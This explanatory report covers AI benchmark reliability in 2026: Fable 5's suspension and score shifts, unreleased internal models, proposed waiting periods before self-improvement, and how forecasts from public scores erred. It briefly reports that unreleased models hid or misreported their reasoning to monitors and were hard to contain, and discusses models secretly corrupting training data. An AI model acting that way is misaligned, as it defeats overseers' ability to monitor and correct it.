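Soon after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its launch page has an apology for the disruption and a later notice that the models were back, but neither includes dates or a reason. Fable 5 was probably back before Opus 5 came out on 24 July, because the runner-up in Mercor's comparison of the returned model was Opus 4.8, not the stronger Opus 5.

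Mercor, a company that hires experts to build tests and training data, refers to "added safeguards" in the returned model. A problem with the original safeguards is therefore a plausible reason for the withdrawal, but Anthropic could also have used the interruption to make a change it had already planned.

The change in scores is better documented. Mercor ran its software-engineering test, APEX-SWE, on the model before and after the suspension. The score fell from 61.3% to 59.3% on tasks that involved connecting software systems, and from 69.7% to 50.3% on tasks that involved finding faults from a running system's logs and measurements. The two kinds of task count equally, so the overall score fell from about 65.5% to 54.8%, and Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 shrank from about 20 points to 9.5. The score barely changed on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of other professional work.

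The name "Claude Fable 5" therefore refers to at least two deployed models with different scores on the same test. Anthropic can adjust the classifiers again at any time, so results should be reported with a date as well as a model name.

### Later versions

Later models have been easier to test in some respects. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 addressed the frequent refusals of harmless science questions. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 for launch day and published verified scores on all three of its puzzle series, including 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). However, the short testing window limited ARC Prize to one reasoning level on ARC-AGI-3.

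Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company kept the two-version arrangement with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Refusals remained common in biology and cybersecurity, but Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to separate the models' contributions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks. The blended score was 85.02% (227 tasks), and the strict score was 79.03% (211 tasks). Runs with fallback therefore passed 16 of the 23 tasks (70%), and Fable 5.1 alone passed 211 of the other 244 (86%).

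That 8.6% fallback rate is less than half the 20.9% in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, though the testers and perhaps the settings differed. Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output text in its tests of Fable 5.1. That share isn't comparable to the earlier 8%, which was a share of tasks.

The overall indexes are also hard to compare over time. Vals AI announced 75.15% for Fable 5 at launch, but its page now gives 66.54%, probably because the company has changed the tests in its index. The 67.87% it announced for Fable 5.1 is below Fable 5's launch score but above its current one. Artificial Analysis likewise now lists Fable 5 at 62 instead of 64.9, which puts it four points below Fable 5.1.

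Testers disagree about how much the safeguards have eased. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) found that Fable 5.1 "does security work now", and the model completed 58 of the paper's 63 programming runs. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that the model still refused many biology requests, both dangerous and harmless. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In a typical case, it had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for text. A tester who has not turned on fallback would pay for that work and record a failure.

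## Models used inside companies but not released

Outsiders could test a filtered version of Mythos 5, called Fable 5. They have no version of the strongest models inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, so they have to rely on company statements, a few remarkable results, and what employees tell reporters.

### What outsiders know

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news outlet Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer thought the unreleased ones could be released safely. In internal tests the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain. Some hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to the people monitoring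 them.

The report contains a lot of testimony, and Anthropic also seems to assume such models exist, since its spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". But the report contains no scores, and "far more powerful" could mean a lead of three months or a year. The people most worried about safety may also be the most willing to talk to a reporter, so it is hard to know how many of their colleagues agree.

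Results that companies credit to internal models are firmer evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Mills also blames unreleased models for some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face.

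Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, so these results show that internal models can do extraordinary mathematics. But companies announce only the successes, so unlike a benchmark score, the results don't show how often a model fails. They also don't show whether a public model would have found the same proofs with the same help and computing time.

Anthropic has also said that it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company paused releases to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

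Pausing releases widens the gap between internal and public models if staff keep using the newer models, while delaying internal deployment keeps the gap smaller. Outsiders can't work out the net effect without the models' names and dates. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

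### How long companies keep models to themselves

In 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the models inside the labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. After GPT-5 came out in 2025, one forum commenter assumed that internal models were usually about six months ahead. Another replied that they were sometimes several months ahead on particular benchmarks, but not in general. Murati had inside knowledge but gave no figure, and the commenters were guessing.

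A few public dates give a better idea, although none of them marks the day when staff began to use a model.

| Model | Delay before release | What the delay covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 7 months | From the end of its first training in August 2022 to its release in March 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | 2 to 5 months | From training to release, if Anthropic's rough date refers to this version |
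| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 6 to 9 months | From training to release, if the rough date refers to this version |
| o3 | 117 days | From OpenAI's announcement on 20 December 2024 to the release of a different version on 16 April 2025 |

The two Claude estimates rest on a January 2025 remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Sonnet had been trained nine to 12 months earlier. He did not make clear which version he meant. The GPT-4 figure is roughly the longest that OpenAI's staff could have used the finished base model before customers got GPT-4. The 117 days for o3 are a minimum, because OpenAI had the model before announcing it.

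Even with better records, the delay between internal use and release would depend on what counts as internal use. If a safety team receives a model in week 0, the whole company in week 6 and customers in week 20, the delay is 20 weeks counted from the safety team's first access and 14 weeks counted from company-wide access. Companies also keep tuning models between these stages, so customers may not receive the same version that staff first used.

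The figures in the table are too few and too different in kind to show a trend, and all predate 2026. The models in Mills's report are still unreleased, and some may never be released. A release delay of a given length also hides more progress when models are improving faster.

### Why the gap may grow

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects companies to wait longer before releasing their best models, because the drawbacks of release are growing and the benefits are shrinking. His argument concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. A company that wants to do this quickly may see customers as a distraction.

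Much of the burden of releasing a model is ordinary work. The company first has to build safeguard classifiers and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model for tasks that customers want but that are of little use in AI research, such as designing slides. Patel also expects releases to cause political problems. If each new model threatened another group of office workers, releases could provoke the public or the government, while internal research would attract less attention.

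*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, because of security concerns.

Patel thinks a company would earn more in the long run by being the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than by selling a little more of its current models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes him citing a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and an estimated 70% or more of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments or the company's own use of Claude.

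If the first two figures are right, internal use rose from less than one-ninth of outside use to about half of it, so it grew at least 4.5 times as fast. But the figures come from an investor, not Anthropic, and they cover released versions of Claude as well as unreleased ones. They suggest that Anthropic is using its own product more, but not that it is holding back better models for longer.

Patel's account of the costs is more convincing than his account of the benefits. Companies need revenue to pay for computing power, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who expect it to keep up with competitors. But a company may be able to earn that revenue without releasing its best model. Some people told Mills that companies could keep frontier models internal and sell products built with them for business, science and mathematics. Customers would receive only the results, so testers could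 not send the models benchmark questions.

### Two versions of a waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines possible legislation to slow recursive self-improvement without stopping AI development. He considers stopping it neither feasible nor desirable. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and a general effort to control the pace of progress. He also wants a waiting period before a company can use a much stronger model to improve the next generation of models.

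Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's proposal for a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, the company could not use the model to "enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, calls this "far shorter" than what Amodei wants from the law, and the Straits Times article describes it as a sign of pressure from investors.

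Amodei's rule never requires a company to release the model. Patel supports the waiting period but would also bar a company from using any model to build a successor until that model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. A company could still keep a model private if it didn't use it to develop a more capable one.

Patel's rule starts the waiting period at release instead of at the end of training. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January and needs 60 days to prepare it for release. Under a 90-day version of Amodei's rule, the company could use the model for AI research from 1 April. Under Patel's rule, the 90 days would begin on 2 March and end on 31 May. If preparation takes *g* days, the total wait under Patel's rule is *g* + 90 days, and a company that never releases the model could never use it for AI research.

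Patel's version would also help outside testers more. Any model that a company used to build its successor would have been public for three months, enough time for independent groups to test it and compare it with others. Under Amodei's rule, the model used for the research might have no public test results.

Neither rule would halt research, because staff could keep using the previous model. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, roughly estimated the effect using the group's mathematical model of AI progress. He assumed that a wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to every improvement in a company's models, starting in January 2027. In the model, this delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. A 14-day wait delayed them by about two and four weeks, respectively.

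Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say this is because the best AI model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. The two studies agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both depend on the same model. Patel's rule would probably cause a longer delay than Amodei's because its waiting period starts later.

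### Misuse by determined users

Some employees in Mills's report think the best internal models are too dangerous to release because a determined user might keep rewording a request until the model helped with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a company with such unreliable safeguards should be even less willing to let the model build its successor. He argues that the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before self-improvement. If its monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a weapon, they can't be trusted to catch one secretly corrupting the training data of future models.

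This is a good argument against treating internal use as the safe option, but the risks of internal use and public release overlap less than Patel suggests. A public model has to withstand use by huge numbers of strangers, some of them malicious. If one attempt in a million gets past the safeguards, ten million attempts will produce about ten successes. A company's staff are far fewer, and the company can vet them, so a model could be safe for them to use and still be too dangerous to sell.

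Broad filters like Fable 5's can reduce misuse, but they do little to help detect sabotage that looks like ordinary programming. AdamYedidia, whom Patel largely persuaded, doubts that three months of public use without incident would be strong evidence that a model was safe to use for self-improvement.

Patel wants companies to take the time they need on safeguards, but his rule could also encourage them to rush. Because the rule counts time from release, each extra week spent on safeguards would delay the company's own research by a week. A minimum standard for safeguards, checked by someone outside the company, would reduce this problem.

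### Help to competitors

A public release also gives rivals access to a stronger model, possibly while its maker is still waiting to use it for research. To prevent this, Patel would allow the public version to refuse frontier machine-learning work. He considers Fable 5 an acceptable public counterpart to Mythos 5, so the two versions would not need identical safeguards.

Refusals would not stop all of the help, because much AI research is ordinary programming and data analysis, which are hard to block without making the product worse for other customers. Rivals could also try distillation, which Anthropic screened for in Fable 5. Patel wants the rule to cover the whole industry, but an American law might not bind a Chinese company, which could use the new model immediately while the American company that made it waited.

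The refusals would also make the public tests less useful. Skill at AI research is the ability that matters most for self-improvement, and outsiders could not measure it in a public model that refused such work. They would learn how well the model wrote essays or repaired software, but not what it could do for the company's own researchers.

### Testing without a public release

Outside testers might learn more from private access to the unfiltered model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang proposes a waiting period based on such tests. The company would give an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. The company could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially 10 days and perhaps later rising to 90. The auditor could approve earlier use in an emergency.

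The filing date would provide some of the information missing from the table of delays. An auditor who could inspect the weights could also confirm that staff used the same version the testers had examined. Chatbot Arena had no such check for Llama 4 Maverick. A hash of the weights does not cover the system prompt or tools, though, so the auditor would need a record of those too.

In private testing, the company may restrict what testers see and publish. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them good choices but finds that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

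Even testers with full access would have to make difficult judgements. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor's private verdict that a model is safe would give other researchers little to examine or build on. Publishing the evidence would help, and most of it could be shared without releasing the model.

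Patel also hopes that a release would make the public and governments take AI more seriously, and prevent one company from gaining too much power through a model that nobody else can use. Private testing does little for either aim. Ordinary users also notice things that a small team may miss, as they did with Maverick. But an auditor with access to the unfiltered internal model and freedom to publish would learn more about how much it can speed up AI research than the public could from a version that refused such work.

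## Forecasts of AI progress made from public scores

People who forecast AI progress usually work from public test results. They plot the scores of successive models against their release dates, fit a line or curve, and extend it into the future. When companies keep their strongest models private, even the newest points on the plot are out of date.

Missing results can also distort a forecast in other ways. If nobody has run an important model on a benchmark, the series has a gap. If developers publish only their better scores, the trend line is too high. If a score comes out weeks after the model does, a forecaster may unknowingly start from an old record. Several groups have scored old forecasts, so readers can check how much of the error these problems could have caused.

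### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark can track AI progress for only a few years, because weak models score near zero on hard tests and strong models score near 100% on easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new scores arrive. Google DeepMind funded the original work, and two of the five authors work there.

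The method gives each model *m* a capability *C*ₘ and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_b and a slope *α*_b. It then assumes that

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Scores climb quickly from near zero to near 100% as models improve if the slope is steep. A shallow slope suits a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks. The formula resembles the one Chatbot Arena uses to rate models, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model.

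A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and adjusts them until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fixed one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1.

Suppose there are three models and two tests. The easy test has a difficulty of 0, and both tests have a slope of 1.

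| | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not run | 0 |
| Model B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model C | Not run | 73% | 4 |

Model A scores 50% on the easy test, which puts its capability at 0. Model B scores 88%, so its capability is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. On the hard test, B scores 27%. Since ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, the hard test's difficulty is one unit above B's capability, or about 3. Model C scores 73% on the hard test, which puts its capability one unit above that difficulty, at about 4. The equation predicts that C would score 98% on the easy test, although nobody ran C on it.

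C can be compared with A only through model B. Without B's score on the hard test, C's capability and the test's difficulty could both rise by ten units and the prediction for C would still be 73%. Even with B's score, the slope of the hard test was an assumption. If the slope were 2, B's score would imply a test difficulty of 2.5, and C's capability would be 3, half as far above B's as before. Running model A on the hard test would help show which slope is right, because A should score about 5% if the slope is 1 and under 1% if it is 2.

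The method therefore needs many models with scores on the same tests. Ho and colleagues excluded any model with three or fewer scores. The remaining 179 models had 1,324 scores out of 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark, so about four-fifths of the table was empty. Epoch AI, which now covers 264 models on 59 benchmarks, still excludes models with fewer than four scores, so a new model with three excellent results has no ECI. In its 2026 data on open and closed models, Google's Gemma 4 31B has no ECI, although anyone can download it. Neither does AI co-mathematician, a Google system listed as unreleased.

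The equation handles missing scores well as long as they would have been no better or worse than the model's other scores. Selective reporting breaks that condition. Ho and colleagues found that recent Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several did worse than predicted on the image-based benchmark GeoBench. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If Anthropic published only programming scores and nobody else tested its models, the equation would overestimate their capability.

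Epoch AI limits this risk by running 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and taking another 32 from outside leaderboards. The other 14, nearly all old, rely on scores that developers reported. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, from different reasoning settings or hosts, Epoch AI uses the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. That probably gives a small advantage to models that testers have run in many configurations.

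Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They warned that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks were probably too high, because few models had yet done well on those tests. If so, a forecaster who relied on these estimates would overestimate how long the tests will stay difficult for models.

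### METR's time horizons

An ECI number means little on its own, so many forecasters prefer the time horizon, whose measurement is described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length, measured in human time. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, though the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

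METR's first dataset, released in March 2025, showed the best models' time horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 (METR, 2026). Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks.

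The ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and converted one into the other with

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

An increase of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, which means it doubles about every four months. GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 in late 2025, so another year at the same rate gives 3.20, or a time horizon of about 23 hours. METR's figure a year later was 27 hours. It was based on different tasks, but it is close enough that extending the public trend would have given a good forecast.

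The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Many of those times are estimates, and in January 2026 METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

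Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may have come from models crossing the range where difficulty rises little with task length.

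METR's measurements are also incomplete and sometimes late. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. After an update on 8 May 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. All three were public, so the results were missing because METR had limited capacity, not because a company had refused access.

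### Forecasts before 2023

The first scored forecasts were far too low. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI forecasting, describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021 with superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. They expected the best score on the MMLU exam to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, they expected a best score of 13% and thought that more than 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%.

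Missing results do not explain these errors well. MATH came out only in January 2021, with a top score of about 7%, so the forecasters had almost no trend to extend. The paper that introduced it also suggested that larger models alone would not bring substantial progress. Steinhardt, a specialist, had expected even less progress on MATH than the superforecasters did.

With another year of data, Steinhardt did much better. In mid-2022 he gave a range of possible scores for July 2023. The actual results were at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU.

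Other forecasters still underestimated AI progress in a tournament later in 2022. OpenAI had finished GPT-4's initial training in August but did not publish its MMLU score of 86.4% until March 2023. If it had published the score that autumn, superforecasters would probably have raised their MMLU forecasts immediately.

### The survey for 2025

Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, predicted what the best scores would be at the end of the year. The table gives the median forecasts. RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, uses a scale on which human experts score 1.

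| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test, had the largest error, partly because many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that would invite scrutiny. The companies reported them anyway. Epoch AI suspects that a similar expectation had a smaller effect on forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Their main mistake, though, was underestimating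 how much models would help people without expert training.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, which was seven points too high. Some respondents had started from the old record of 55%, because the organisers added o3's score of 71.7% only several weeks after the survey opened. This lower starting point should have reduced the forecast, not raised it. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held the scores down, because it put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's audit suggests a higher rate, as it found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 problems. If models could solve none of those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below the forecast. But models had between them solved 87% of the problems, possibly from memory in some cases, so the faults did not set a hard limit.

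Late and missing results also affected how accurate the forecasts appear. Epoch AI first recorded an OSWorld result of 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6% after publishing its review. The correction raised the apparent error from about six points to nearly 13. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, which would make the forecast less accurate than it looks.

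The respondents did worse on some questions unrelated to benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. More test scores would hardly have helped them answer either question.

### Forecasts for 2026

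In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts were closer but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Part of that jump came from Epoch AI correcting many faulty problems in between. If only about 57% of the original problems were sound, 94% on the corrected version is equivalent to about 54% on the original. That cuts the error in Todd's forecast from 62 points to 22, which is still large. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models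 reached 53% a year early.

Todd gives two reasons for the forecast errors, and neither involves missing scores. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Under the ECI equation with a slope of 1, going from 2% to 4% takes 0.71 units of capability and going from 10% to 20% takes 0.81, but going from 10% to 12% takes only 0.20. Someone who expects scores to rise in equal steps of percentage points will therefore be too pessimistic about a hard new benchmark.

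The most striking error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey on when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI helped to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because of doubt that success on problems with known answers would carry over to new discoveries. No company could have corrected the 2024 survey by disclosing internal information, because the models that later solved such problems did not exist yet.

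Other forecasters expected too much progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described rapid progress towards superintelligence. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this figure to about 75%. If companies had better models that they had not released, true progress would have been somewhat closer to the scenario than these figures suggest.

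METR's time horizon shows that forecasting can be hard even when the method is public and results are frequent. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new result was weak evidence. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to Cotra's first forecast and far below the second. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks changed, but the March revision was probably too large.

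### How much error missing results can explain

If companies' best models are *d* months ahead of the public ones and progress is steady, a forecast made from public scores will be about *d* months late in predicting what any AI, public or not, can do. The rough estimates of past leads ran from two to nine months. A lead of that size could explain only a small part of the error in Todd's FrontierMath forecast, which was more than three years late, or in the researchers' forecast about mathematics, which was nearly three decades late.

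Hidden results matter more over short periods, since nine months is most of the error in a forecast that is a year late. They also matter when progress changes speed, because a forecaster who extends the old trend will be wrong by more each month. But the 2025 survey suggests that ordinary causes are usually enough to explain forecast errors. Its respondents, using the same public information, were too low on Cybench, too high on SWE-bench Verified and almost exactly right on FrontierMath. A general shortage of results would tend to push all their forecasts in the same direction.

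### Open models on public and private tests

Selective reporting and contamination may distort comparisons between models more than they distort the overall trend. One such comparison measures how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Forecasters use this lag to estimate when people will be able to run models as capable as today's best closed ones on their own computers, without the developer's filters.

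A 2026 comparison found that open models trailed closed ones by eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six months on public ones. Each lag was the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a benchmark and an open model first doing so, with the scores usually set five points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The comparison used about 110 such lags from eight private benchmarks and nine public ones.

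The obvious explanation is that the developers of open models had trained on public test questions or tuned their models to do well on familiar tests. Either would raise the models' scores on public tests but not on private ones. Developers of closed models may do this too, but a large company with many business customers has other training data and perhaps less need to impress people with benchmarks.

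Other explanations are plausible. Testers with private questions often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own service and instead use an outside host that promises not to store data. Some hosts run the models badly, which would lower open models' scores on private tests in particular. The two groups of benchmarks also cover different subjects. All three tests in the comparison's "reasoning" category were private, so open models may score lower on private tests because they are weaker at reasoning. Several of the older public benchmarks also relied on scores that developers reported themselves, using settings they chose.

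Some of the private tests weren't fully private either. OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath's problems, and ARC Prize had sent its semi-private puzzles to closed models through their makers' APIs. If closed models benefited from this exposure, they reached each score earlier than they otherwise would have, and the lag measured on private tests is too long.

Gaps in testing can also make the measured lag too long. If a tester skipped the first open model that could have passed a mark, the lag is counted up to a later open model that did pass. The researchers who made the comparison tried to exclude such cases, using Claude Opus 4.7 for most of the initial judgements. They also noted that the first model to pass a mark has often been lucky. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances at a lucky early pass.

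Epoch AI found a shorter lag on the ECI, an average of four months since January 2026, although the index includes many private tests. The 17-benchmark comparison uses a different method, counting every mark that an open model passes on its release, including some that closed models had passed long before. There is therefore reasonable evidence that public and private tests differ, but the cause is uncertain. A tester could learn more by writing new questions in the style of a public benchmark and giving the old and new questions to the same models on the same hosts. If open models lost more points than closed ones on the new questions, contamination or tuning to the test would be the likely reason.

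### The effect of a release delay

Unreleased models are the one source of missing results that better public testing can't fix. The effect of a delay is easy to calculate if internal models follow the same trend as public ones. If time horizons double every *T* months and a company holds its models back for *d* months, its best internal model has a time horizon longer than its best public one by a factor of

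2^(*d*/*T*).

A three-month delay hides growth in the length of tasks AI models can complete by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, if that length doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, and by about 1.3 under the older seven-month doubling time.

| Release delay | Factor concealed if horizons double every 7 months | Factor concealed if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 |
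| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |

If the best public model has a time horizon of 27 hours, a three-month release delay implies an internal model at about 48 hours, and a nine-month delay implies one at more than 150 hours. Companies could therefore conceal more progress than before without changing their release schedules.

A constant delay shifts the public trend a few months later than the internal trend but leaves the doubling time unchanged. If the delay instead lengthens by *g* months each month, an internal doubling time of *T* appears in public scores as *T*/(1 − *g*). Suppose the delay grows from two months to five over a year, so that *g* is 0.25. The time horizons of internal models double every 3.6 months, but those of public models appear to double every 4.8, so a forecaster would see a slowdown that had not happened.

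The assumption that internal and public models follow the same trend could also be wrong. An internal model may be specialized for mathematics or AI research, or may lack the later tuning that makes a product useful. If AI has begun to speed up the companies' own research, their newest models could also be improving faster than the public trend, and the change would appear in public scores only after those models were released.

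In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all six forecasters in a group thought a company would probably prefer an all-AI research staff to the best human researchers working without AI in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the six, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group changed their forecasts because METR had estimated Anthropic's rate of progress from data inside the company.

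## METR's review of Anthropic's private data, 2026

The estimate that moved those forecasters came from a review inside Anthropic by METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used data on models that outsiders could not test to examine how much AI is speeding up the company's own research and development. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have little means of checking that conclusion.

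### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the review ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees, or roughly half a year of one person's time. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

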